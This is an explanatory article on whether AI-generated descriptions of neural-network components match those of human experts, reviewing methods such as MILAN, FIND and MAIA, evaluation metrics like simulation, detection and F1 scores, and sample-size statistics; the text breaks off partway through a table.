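# Can AI-Generated Descriptions Replace Human Experts in Interpretability? Evidence from Head-to-Head Comparisons

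## What is being described, and who writes the descriptions?

Interpretability researchers look inside neural networks to study how they produce their outputs. A network's inner workings come from training, not detailed human design, and take the form of a very long list of numbers, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the various parts do. Much of this work involves studying one part, or component, and writing a short description of it, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Other researchers then search the descriptions for components that matter to them, such as those connected with deception or with security holes in code. Large models contain millions of components, far more than people could describe one at a time, so researchers now use AI systems to write many of the descriptions. Several studies have tested whether these systems write descriptions as well as people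 do, and the results depend a good deal on the kind of component, the method of writing and which people the systems are compared with.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A network passes its input through a series of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers and puts out a single number, its activation for that input. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) gives the example of a neuron in a network trained to classify scenes. The neuron activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals nearby, so "grass near animals" is a reasonable description of it.

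Many neurons are less obliging. The same work shows one that responds to dog faces and also to cupcakes. Because of such mixtures researchers often describe features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's activations, that is, a particular weighted combination of many neurons. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. If $x$ is the list of activations at some point in the model, the SAE approximates it as

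$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises large values of $f_i$, which keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given input.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One feature is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. The researchers inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand and found the features much easier to understand.

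Some components are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found a feature that has no simple pattern in its inputs but, when active, makes the model produce words related to reputation.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task. Describing a component means saying what it contributes to that task. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, a two-layer network that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". A block in the first layer marks each "x". In the second layer, an attention head (a component that combines information from different positions in the text) gathers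 those marks into the running fraction. Circuits in ordinary language models are bigger. The best-known one, which picks out the indirect object of a sentence in the early model GPT-2 small, has 26 attention heads.

### One description, written by hand

Templeton and colleagues looked for features that activate on computer code, because statements about code can be clearly right or wrong. They gave the model a short Python function for adding two numbers, with the variable "right" misspelled once as "rihgt". One feature fired almost continuously from the misspelling onward.

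The researchers settled on "a broad variety of errors in code" as the feature's description after ruling out three others. The first was typos in Python, which was too narrow because the feature also fired when they put the same typo into programs in C and Scheme. The second was typos in general, but the feature did not fire on an ordinary English request about walking directions that contained the same "rihgt". The third was typos in code, but the feature also fired on a division by zero and on a function call with invalid input, where nothing is misspelled. Finally, they read dataset passages that activate the feature and found array overflows, attempts to add a string to an integer, and programs exiting with an error code. They added that they had not shown that the feature covers every kind of error.

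To describe a component, someone collects exemplars (inputs that activate it, usually the strongest ones), guesses at a pattern, tries inputs that might disprove the guess, and revises the text. The order can vary, and in this case the exemplars came last. Much of the useful evidence came from counterexamples. The description "typos" fits the Python, C and Scheme programs, and it took a sentence about walking directions to rule it out.

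The researchers then changed the feature's activation directly. When they set it to three times its maximum, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they set it to a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the fault. These experiments gave them their first evidence of what the feature does, since their earlier evidence only showed what activates it.

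### The same job done by AI

Paulo and colleagues built a typical one-shot method, meaning one that writes descriptions from a fixed set of evidence without running experiments. It runs the model being studied over 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature activates. For each feature, it picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marks the activating tokens and lists their activation strengths. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then writes a description from these excerpts. In one example, the excerpts include "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and Llama describes the feature as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal. A million descriptions cost about $200 with this method.

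This method produces a description from exemplars, without using counterexamples or revising the result. A second model scores the finished description so that users can discard bad ones. For the code feature, forty varied excerpts might well include a division by zero, which would rule out "typos in code", but they could never include the misspelled walking directions, because the feature fires on every excerpt. The method therefore offers some protection against descriptions that are too narrow but very little against ones that are too broad.

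The choice of exemplars also affects the description. Paulo and colleagues found that showing only the most strongly activating exemplars often gives a precise description that misses the feature's weaker activations, while sampling evenly across all strengths can give one too vague to mean much. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues checked whether neurons activated on all and only the strings that fit GPT-4's descriptions. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates.

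An interpretability agent is an AI system that restores the missing stages by choosing and running its own experiments before it writes a final description. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested an early one on more than 2,000 artificial functions with known correct descriptions. One function returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for South American countries. An agent that tries Japan and Mexico will conclude that the function gives capitals, but will find the exception if it then tries Peru. The tested agent did better than methods that read ready-made examples, though its best version still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

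Agents that have a testing stage may still test badly. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models from early 2026 usually formed sensible first hypotheses and went wrong more often afterwards, through incomplete test plans or code that crashed. Agents also have a limited number of rounds. In *From Input to Output* (2026), the agent gets up to 10 rounds of revision per feature, and in *AnyBottle* (2026), which labels visual concepts, the agent has to conclude after 25. In nearly all of these systems, the agent starts from a component that somebody else has picked.

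### From crowd annotation to agents

Early automatic methods chose a label for each vision neuron from a fixed list of concepts, such as objects and materials, so they could not describe anything outside the list. Hernandez and colleagues instead collected free-text descriptions from people. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models and showed the 15 images that most activated each neuron, with the relevant regions highlighted, to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Their dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, contains about 60,000 one-sentence descriptions, which they used to train a labeller called MILAN. In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, and OpenAI released all 307,200 neurons with their descriptions. The *FIND* agent appeared the same year,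 and MAIA, an agent for vision models, appeared in 2024. Researchers were still using a version of MAIA in October 2026, in *AnyBottle*.

MILAN is worth a closer look, since later studies use it as the method to beat. Given a neuron's exemplars $E$, it searches for the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term measures how likely a person shown these images would be to write $d$. The second measures how likely people are to write $d$ about any neuron, and subtracting it (with $\lambda = 0.2$) penalizes stock phrases. MILAN estimates both from the workers' sentences, so it is in effect a model of what a Mechanical Turk worker would say. Its descriptions were blander than the workers', averaging 2.7 words against 4.5, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words against 4,600. It could be badly wrong on unfamiliar material, describing one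 neuron that responds to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes". *CoSy* (2024), a method for evaluating such descriptions, lists the need for a curated human dataset as MILAN's main limitation.

### Which humans?

A study that reports a comparison with "humans" may mean any of several quite different groups.

Crowd workers are the cheapest. The MILANNOTATIONS workers passed a short qualification test, spent about 30 seconds on each neuron and earned 8 cents for it. They saw a fixed set of images and could not try others. This is the one-shot method with a person interpreting the images, so beating these workers does not show that an AI system would beat people who could test their descriptions.

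The workers did not agree with each other much either. Their descriptions scored between 0.17 and 0.27 against one another on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are. MILAN's descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against the workers' on four networks it had not trained on. The two ranges may not be strictly comparable, since the score can depend on how many reference texts each description is compared with. A model that has learned the typical answer can match the crowd's descriptions better than one worker does, without having any more information about the neuron.

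Paid contractors follow a study's instructions and don't need to know how a neural network works. The credits in Bills and colleagues' paper list contractors who wrote and evaluated descriptions, and separately mention early baselines written by researchers, so the human-written descriptions in a single project can come from both groups.

Some studies recruit interpretability researchers as participants, who know which guesses tend to fail and can write code to test them. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), people in the MAIA study received the same instructions and tools as the agent.

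Researchers who write descriptions for their own papers have more time and can choose what to publish. Templeton and colleagues say they picked their introductory features because the features had straightforward interpretations. Another difficulty is that an AI system may have read the published analyses. Khan and colleagues left the famous 26-head circuit out of their benchmark because an agent might remember the answer instead of working it out.

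Finally, the experts may be specialists from other fields. Suppose a network reads chest X-rays and one of its neurons responds to an early sign of disease. A radiologist may immediately recognise the sign in exemplars that look like grey smudges to an interpretability researcher, but may never think to try a counterexample.

These groups differ in time, tools, knowledge of networks and knowledge of the subject, and no single ranking of them holds for all four. A system that describes a neuron better than a crowd worker who writes a sentence in 30 seconds could still do worse than a researcher who has an afternoon and can query the neuron. A system that beats the researcher on photographs of animals could also do worse than the radiologist on X-rays.

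### Three meanings of "replace"

"Replace" is as ambiguous as "human", as one of MILAN's early uses shows. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to test whether image classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces still learn to detect faces. MILAN described neurons in 12 such models, and the researchers inspected by eye every neuron whose description contained words like "face" or "nose". They counted 142 face neurons, against 213 in models trained on ordinary photographs. People decided to look for faces, MILAN wrote the descriptions, and people judged them. An AI system could take over any one of these jobs without being fit for the other two.

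Most head-to-head comparisons test whether AI systems can write descriptions as good as those of human experts. Judging descriptions is a different skill, and AI systems already do a lot of it. Khan and colleagues used two language models to grade their agents' descriptions, and compared the grades with those of two people on 68 descriptions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models agreed with the people at 0.76, and the two people agreed with each other at 0.83. In *From Input to Output*, an agent writes all the descriptions, and two researchers with SAE experience rate a sample of 40 features without seeing the system's scores. Because the researchers wrote no descriptions themselves, their ratings can show whether experts find the agent's descriptions acceptable, but not whether experts would have written better ones.

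Deciding what to investigate is the least automated step. Atkinson and Feucht think the hard parts of interpretability are mostly conceptual, since nobody knows which units of a network should be described or what form the descriptions should take. Khan and colleagues gave their agent the circuit to investigate. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) is a partial exception. It uses one agent to find features and another to explain them, but people chose the model, Gemma-2-2B, and had both agents work on SAE features.

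## How can two descriptions of the same component be compared?

A person and an AI system rarely describe the same component in the same words, so researchers need a way to decide which description is better. One way is to build an artificial component with a known correct description and have a judge choose which of the two descriptions is closer to it. Another is to measure how well each description predicts the component's activations. Researchers can also write new inputs that fit a description and see whether the component responds, or compare the description with a published expert analysis. Each of these tests misses certain errors, so the description that scores better on one test may score worse on another.

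### Too broad or too narrow

In a 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

Recall and precision measure these errors separately. Recall is the share of activating passages that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting passages that activate the feature. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the feature activates on 100 of 10,000 passages, 60 containing "don't stop" and 40 containing "won't stop". Another 400 passages contain "stop" in other contexts, such as "bus stop". The broad description then fits 500 passages. It covers all 100 activating passages, so its recall is 100%, but its precision is 100/500, or 20%. The narrow description fits 60 passages, all of them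 activating, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 60%.

Someone who relies on the broad description will expect the feature at every bus stop and be wrong four times in five. Someone who relies on the narrow one will miss two activations in five but raise no false alarms. A common way to combine the two numbers is the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

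which gives 0.33 for the broad description and 0.75 for the narrow one. Several popular tests rank them the other way round.

### Choosing against a known answer

The cleanest comparisons use components that researchers have built themselves. In the simplest version, a judge sees the correct description and two attempts at it, and must pick the closer one. The MAIA study used this kind of forced choice. The result is a win rate, which ranks the two writers but does not show whether either is good, because two equally bad writers will each win half the time.

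FIND, Schwettmann and colleagues' benchmark of artificial functions, has a variant that tests one description at a time. It contains 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of text, and 275 imitation neural components, in which a language model follows a hidden rule. To test a description such as "gives a country's capital", an evaluator model reads it alongside three examples of inputs and outputs. One comes from the function being described (Germany, Berlin) and two from other functions (Germany, Europe; ruby, red). The evaluator has to pick the example that fits the description, and it does this for ten sets of examples per function. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

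When researchers know the right answer, they can test the evaluator as well as the description. Schwettmann and colleagues gave several evaluators the correct descriptions, so a perfect evaluator would score 100%. GPT-4 scored between 90% and 96%, depending on function type. A smaller model, Vicuna-13B, scored close to chance at first, but between 96% and nearly 100% after they trained it for the task. When the trained evaluator picks the wrong example, the error probably comes from the description. With a real neuron, a low score could also come from a poor evaluator, or from a neuron that has no simple pattern to describe.

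Known answers also show which errors a test misses. When GPT-4 compared descriptions directly with the correct ones, it treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same. The choice among three examples is more sensitive to such differences, but an imprecise description can still score well because the wrong examples come from unrelated functions. For functions with an exception, such as the one for capitals that excludes South America, only two of the ten sets involve the exception, so a description that omits it can get the other eight right and perhaps one more by luck. The AI systems almost always missed the exceptions, yet their descriptions of these functions scored slightly higher than their descriptions of functions without exceptions.

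GPT-4's results on the string functions illustrate how much this matters. Working as an agent, GPT-4 wrote a description and a short program for each function. The descriptions scored 82% on the choice test, while the programs scored 23% when the researchers ran them and compared the outputs with the correct ones. The program test is stricter than most users of descriptions need, but the 82% does not mean that GPT-4 had worked out 82% of the functions.

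Schwettmann and colleagues regard FIND as a test of skills that are necessary but not sufficient for interpreting real networks. An agent that fails on FIND's artificial functions is unlikely to do well on a real network, but one that succeeds may still struggle with components whose behaviour no one designed.

### Predicting the activations

Most real components have no known correct description, so researchers test descriptions by using them to make predictions instead. Someone who reads a good description should be able to say when the component will activate.

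Bills and colleagues introduced the standard version, the simulation score, in their 2023 work on GPT-2. A scorer model reads the description and a piece of text, and predicts an activation for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $s_i$ and the real ones $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

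Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. Predicting the wrong overall scale does not lower the score.

The choice of text matters a great deal. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical SAE feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts, so a small random sample would usually contain no activations. Researchers have therefore tended to use "top-and-random" samples, which mix the most strongly activating passages with random ones.

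Detection is a cheaper test. The scorer reads whole passages and decides for each one whether the component activates somewhere in it. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 20 random passages in which the feature was inactive. Because the two groups differ in size, it reported balanced accuracy, which gives them equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{all activating passages}} + \frac{\text{inactive passages rejected}}{\text{all inactive passages}}\right)$$

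Guessing gives 50%, and so does accepting everything.

The "stop" feature shows how these measures behave. For simplicity, suppose the feature is either on or off in each passage and the scorer applies each description perfectly. The last column uses a top-and-random sample of 50 activating passages (30 with "don't stop" and 20 with "won't stop") and 50 inactive passages, two of which contain "stop" in another context.

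| Description | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Correlation, all 10,000 passages | Correlation, top-and-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Over all 10,000 passages, the narrow description scores much higher than the broad one on correlation. The order reverses on the top-and-random sample because it contains so few misleading uses of "stop" that the broad description is rarely wrong. The broad description scores higher on balanced accuracy even over the full set, because its 400 false alarms are a small share of the 9,900 inactive passages.

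This happens with real neurons too. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures by altering descriptions that were correct or as good as they could find. To imitate a description that is too broad, they doubled the set of inputs it covered by adding random ones. To imitate one that is too narrow, they removed half the set. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Ordinary correlation fell for more than 99% of neurons under either change. When the description became too broad, balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of neurons and top-and-random correlation for 60%. The F1 score passed both tests. The worst failures occurred on components that activate rarely, as SAE features do.

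One remedy is to choose harder inactive passages. If every inactive passage in the "stop" test contained a phrase like "bus stop", the broad description would match them all and its balanced accuracy would drop to 50%, the same as guessing. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 inactive passages per feature in which a similar feature fires. It also uses two language models from different companies, each testing the descriptions that the other wrote, so that neither tests its own.

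In fuzzing, a third prediction test, the scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. EleutherAI used 70 activating passages per feature, 50 with correct marks and 20 with marks on random other tokens. The broad description scores very well, since a scorer who knows only that the feature activates on "stop" can tell a mark on "stop" from a mark on "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using fuzzing and detection together. A description that scores high on fuzzing and lower on detection has probably identified the right token but missed the context.

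Much of the appeal of the two newer tests, detection and fuzzing, is their lower cost. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 70B costs about $600 to $700 by detection or fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

All three tests look only at the inputs that activate a component. For the feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, even a perfect description of its effect would score badly. Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring for such features. They change the feature's activation while the model writes, then measure how much more likely the description seems to a scorer who has read the resulting text. Every prediction test also depends on the scorer, which can misread a good description or make up for a bad one.

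### Writing new inputs

Instead of predicting activations on existing text, researchers can use the description to produce new text. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, built a system called SASC on this idea. A language model writes ten sentences that fit the description and ten unrelated ones, and the researchers run all twenty through the component $f$. The score is

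$$\frac{\text{mean } f(\text{fitting sentences}) - \text{mean } f(\text{unrelated sentences})}{\sigma_f}$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the component's responses to ordinary text. A score of 1 means that sentences fitting the description raise the response by one standard deviation.

*CoSy* does the same for vision neurons. An image generator makes pictures from the description, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. *LINE* (2026), a newer method for describing vision neurons, uses the same test. It reports the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two sets of images, scaled by the spread among the photographs, and the AUC, which is the chance that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random photograph does.

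These tests are good at catching descriptions that are too broad. A model that has to write sentences containing "stop" will soon produce one about a bus stop, which won't activate the feature, and the score will fall. The tests are worse at catching descriptions that are too narrow. Every sentence written from "'stop' after 'don't'" activates the feature, so that description gets full marks even though the feature also activates on "stop" after "won't". Oikarinen and colleagues add that some of the ordinary photographs will happen to show the concept in the description. These stray examples have little effect on the usual scores, but for the same reason the scores barely change when a description covers only half of what it should.

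Writing new inputs tests a description's precision, and real activating passages test its recall, so it makes sense to use both. Huang and colleagues did this in their 2023 check of GPT-4's neuron descriptions and combined the results in an F1 score.

The generator must also be able to write or draw what the description says, which is hard for a description such as "ungrammatical text". Singh and colleagues note that SASC describes only the inputs that produce the strongest responses, not the component's full behaviour.

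### Matching a published analysis

Attention heads and other parts of a circuit do not have a single activation for a scorer to predict, so researchers have compared AI-written descriptions of them with the descriptions in published papers.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) collected six circuit analyses in which experts had grouped the components and described what each group does. An AI system then described the same components without seeing the experts' answers. A judge model, GPT-5, compared each AI-written description with the experts' descriptions of all the groups in that circuit and picked the best match. The first measure is the share of components that the judge matched to the group the experts had assigned.

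The AI system also sorted the components into its own groups and described each group. The judge matched these descriptions in the same way, which gives a second measure. The third measure uses only the groupings. It pairs the AI system's groups with the experts' groups to maximize their overlap, then counts the components that fall in paired groups. An AI system could do well on this measure by grouping heads correctly while being wrong about what they do.

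The judge's task is again a forced choice, and the number of options varies. One of the six circuits has only two groups, so a judge picking at random would be right about half the time. Another has seven, so a random pick would be right about one time in seven. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be only slightly better than chance for the first circuit but far better than chance for the second. Khan and colleagues avoid this problem by having judges grade each description as incorrect, partly correct or correct.

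More seriously, the published answer may be wrong. Experts had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The AI system's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An AI system that described this head accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the experts' label.

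A system may also remember the published analyses. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their system, about the well-known circuit for identifying indirect objects, it listed individual attention heads and their roles without running any experiments. For other circuits, it could often guess something close to the published account. Comparing final answers therefore cannot distinguish a system that ran good experiments from one that remembered or guessed.

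Comparing the wording directly is even worse. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) used a measure of text similarity to compare the output of several labelling methods with the crowd workers' sentences in MILANNOTATIONS. Labelling every neuron "depictions" scored higher than every method. Because the workers disagreed with one another, this vague word was closer to their sentences, on average, than the methods' descriptions were.

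### How many votes are enough?

Suppose that judges compare a person's description with an AI system's, and the AI system wins a share $p$ of $n$ votes. If the votes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Small studies give wide intervals. Singh and colleagues compared SASC's descriptions with 31 that people had written for an earlier study of the language model BERT, counting a win for whichever description had the higher generation score. SASC won 61% of the time, and the interval runs from about 44% to 78%. The true rate could therefore be a modest loss or a large win. (SASC also had an advantage, since it had picked each of its descriptions from five candidates by this same score. The people had written theirs for another purpose.)

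Adding judges helps less than one might expect. If the AI system happened to describe a certain neuron badly, most of the judges who look at that neuron will vote against it, and the tenth vote says little that the first few did not. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each component gets $m$ votes, and any two votes on the same component have correlation $r$, then

$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

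With $r = 0.3$, ten votes on one neuron are worth about 2.7 independent votes. If 5 judges each vote on 40 features, the study has 200 votes, but the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$, so they are worth about 91 independent votes. The margin of error is then about ±10 percentage points, compared with ±7 if all 200 votes were independent.

Spreading the votes across more features is usually better. Two hundred votes on 200 different features, one each, would bring the margin back to 7 points. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well people understand the features of vision models, used its main budget this way, covering between 545 and 1,305 features per model. Repeated judgements make the result more precise for the sampled features, but making the sample more representative of the whole model requires more features.

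Small samples cause the most trouble when a study finds no significant difference between people and an AI system, because that result doesn't show that the two are equally good. If the AI system's true win rate against experts were 45%, a small but real disadvantage, a study with 91 effective votes would detect that disadvantage only about one time in six.

To show parity, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a gap they would be willing to ignore, and then show that the whole interval lies inside it. If they choose 5 points, the interval has to fit between 45% and 55%. This takes at least

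$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 384$$

independent votes. With five judges per feature and $r = 0.3$, that becomes about 845 actual votes on 169 features. Even 384 is a bare minimum, because the interval only just fits if the votes split exactly in half. For an 80% chance of showing parity between two writers who really are equal, a study would need about 1,050 independent votes.

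### Comparing through a third writer

Studies often include three or more writers, such as an AI agent, a group of experts and an older method like MILAN. The Bradley-Terry model uses all their results together. It gives each writer a strength $\pi$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

The model can predict how A would do against B from their records against a third writer, C. Suppose that A beats C in 75% of votes (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C in 90% (odds of 9 to 1). If C has strength 1, then A has strength 3 and B has strength 9, so A should beat B in $3/(3+9)$, or 25%, of the votes between them.

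Results against a third writer, C, are a useful check on a direct comparison between A and B. If A wins half of its direct comparisons with B, but the model predicts a different share from their results against C, the gap may be due to chance, especially when the effective number of votes is small. The model may also be wrong to assume that all writers fall on a single scale of quality. Judges who compare A with C might look mainly at correctness, because C makes obvious mistakes. When they compare A with B and both seem correct, they might judge by style or length instead. The two results would then measure different things, and neither would be a good guide to the other.

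### Can people pass without understanding the feature?

A forced choice between two options is only informative if people who know nothing about the component score 50%. Colin and colleagues checked this for a popular test of vision models, which Zimmermann and colleagues had used in 2023. In that test, people see one set of images that strongly activate a component and another set that barely activate it, then try to pick which of two new images activates it strongly. Researchers had taken a high score to mean that people understood the component.

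In the control experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images reveal little or nothing about what the component responds to, so people should have been guessing. They were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for another network, ViT-B/32.

A person could pick the right image by elimination, without knowing what the component responds to. If the weakly activating images show corn and one of the two new images also shows corn, the other is probably the answer.

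The size of the effect differs between networks, so comparing their raw scores is misleading. In the original study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look easier to understand. But those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and 27 points above the one for ViT-B/32 (after rounding), so by this measure ViT-B/32 looks easier.

The ResNet-50 baseline is well established, but the one for ViT-B/32 is less certain. Colin and colleagues give it an interval of 51.3% to 55.9%, which treats all the trials as independent. But each participant did 40 trials on average, and some people are better at elimination than others. If two trials by the same person had a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect would be almost 3 and the interval would widen to include 50%. The ResNet-50 interval would still exclude 50% after the same correction.

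These trials used images, while a comparison of descriptions would use text, but evaluators can also find the right answer by elimination in text. In FIND's choice among three examples, an evaluator with a vague description can often rule out both wrong answers because they are unrelated to the description. The simplest safeguard is to repeat the test with no description or with a description of another component. EleutherAI did this by giving its scorer random descriptions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that studies with human participants compare their accuracy with a baseline in which people get no explanation.

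## Did an agent match researchers who used the same tools?

The closest thing to a controlled comparison between an AI system and interpretability researchers is *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), which tested MAIA, an agent for vision models that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built on OpenAI's GPT-4V. Eight researchers described some of the same neurons as MAIA, with the same instructions and tools. MAIA clearly beat the older labelling method MILAN, but on real neurons the researchers' descriptions usually predicted activations better than MAIA's. On synthetic neurons, MAIA and the researchers performed about equally well, but the test was too small to show that they were equal. The paper's abstract calls MAIA's descriptions comparable to those of expert human experimenters, which is a stronger claim than the published results support.

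### What MAIA can do

GPT-4V reads images as well as text, and MAIA gives it a small library of Python functions. One function runs a set of images through a chosen neuron and returns the activations, together with copies of the images that highlight the most activating regions. The others produce and interpret images:

- An exemplar function finds the 15 images that most activate the neuron in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
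- Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator, makes new pictures from text prompts.
- InstructPix2Pix, an image editor, changes a picture according to an instruction such as "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt".
- A fresh copy of GPT-4V describes the highlighted regions of a picture, or says what several pictures have in common.
- A log keeps the results for later rounds.

In each round, GPT-4V writes a hypothesis and a short program to test it, then uses the resulting activations and images to revise the hypothesis. It often begins with the exemplars. If they show bow ties, it can generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, and check whether the neuron responds to both. It can also test images unlikely to appear in any photograph collection, such as a horse with antelope horns. When it judges the hypothesis adequate, it writes a longer description and a short label. In MIT CSAIL's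 *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, co-author Tamar Rott Shaham says this repeated testing distinguishes the method from earlier one-shot methods.

The fresh copy of GPT-4V guards against confirmation bias. It is not given the current hypothesis, so the hypothesis cannot affect how it interprets an ambiguous picture.

### The eight researchers

The team ran MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision models. ResNet-152 classifies images, DINO was trained on images without labels, and the image half of CLIP was trained to match images with text. The neurons came from early, middle and late layers.

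The team then recruited eight interpretability researchers who all knew Python. The researchers received MAIA's prompt and a notebook for writing programs with MAIA's functions, and they returned descriptions in MAIA's format. They labelled a random quarter of the neurons in each layer, with one researcher per neuron. The median number of interactions per neuron was 7, though some difficult neurons took as many as 39.

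This design removes the differences in evidence and tools that make comparisons with crowd workers hard to interpret. But with only one label per neuron, we can't tell how much the researchers would have disagreed. They labelled roughly 95 real and synthetic neurons in total, or about a dozen each if they split the work evenly, so one careless or unusually careful participant could have shifted the results noticeably.

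MAIA's tools were also built for an agent. A researcher working alone might search a whole dataset for counterexamples, or change a component's activation and observe the effect on the output, as Templeton and colleagues did with the code-error feature. The study therefore measures how well researchers describe neurons with MAIA's tools, and they might do better with their own.

### Do the descriptions predict responses to new images?

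The team's main test used each description to make new pictures. For each neuron, GPT-4 read the descriptions by MAIA, MILAN and the researcher. From each description, it wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for neutral pictures that should not. For the description "intricate masks", an activating prompt was "A Venetian mask" and a neutral one was "A red bus". This gave a pool of 42 prompts per neuron.

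A second instance of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts in the whole pool that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least. The team generated pictures from these prompts and measured the neuron's activations. If a description is good, the neuron should activate strongly on pictures from the seven best-fitting prompts and weakly on pictures from the other seven.

Pooling the prompts can inflate the score of a vague description. Suppose a neuron responds to spotted dogs, MILAN writes "animals" and the researcher writes "spotted dogs". GPT-4 may match "animals" with some of the researcher's prompts, and MILAN gets credit for pictures that its description would never have produced. This would narrow the gaps between the writers' scores.

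These are the published averages for the pictures that should activate the neuron:

| Model | MILAN | MAIA | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

By these figures, MAIA is level with the researchers on DINO, slightly ahead on CLIP and well behind on ResNet-152, which is presumably why the paper describes it as "often on par" with experts.

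However, the columns do not cover the same neurons. The averages for MAIA and MILAN include all 100 neurons per model, while the researchers labelled only about 25 of them. If those neurons happened to be easier to label or have larger activations, the researchers' average would be higher for that reason alone.

The DINO average for the researchers also looks wrong. The paper gives each layer's mean and number of neurons, so the overall averages can be recalculated. For MAIA and MILAN, the recalculated positive averages match the published ones to within 0.01. For the researchers on DINO, the result is 2.75, far above the published 1.97, and it stays at about 2.6 or higher for any split close to a quarter of each layer. Either the layer means or the overall average must contain an error. The overall average is more likely to be wrong, because MAIA's average for neutral pictures in the same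 row is wrong too. The paper gives it as 0.54, but the layer means give −0.22. If the layer means are right, the researchers beat MAIA on DINO by more than 40%.

### Where the researchers were ahead

The layer means follow a fairly consistent pattern. "Positive" pictures are those that should activate the neuron, and the neuron count is the number MAIA described.

| Model and layer | Neurons | MAIA, positive | MAIA, neutral | Researchers, positive | Researchers, neutral |
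|---|---|---|---|---|---|
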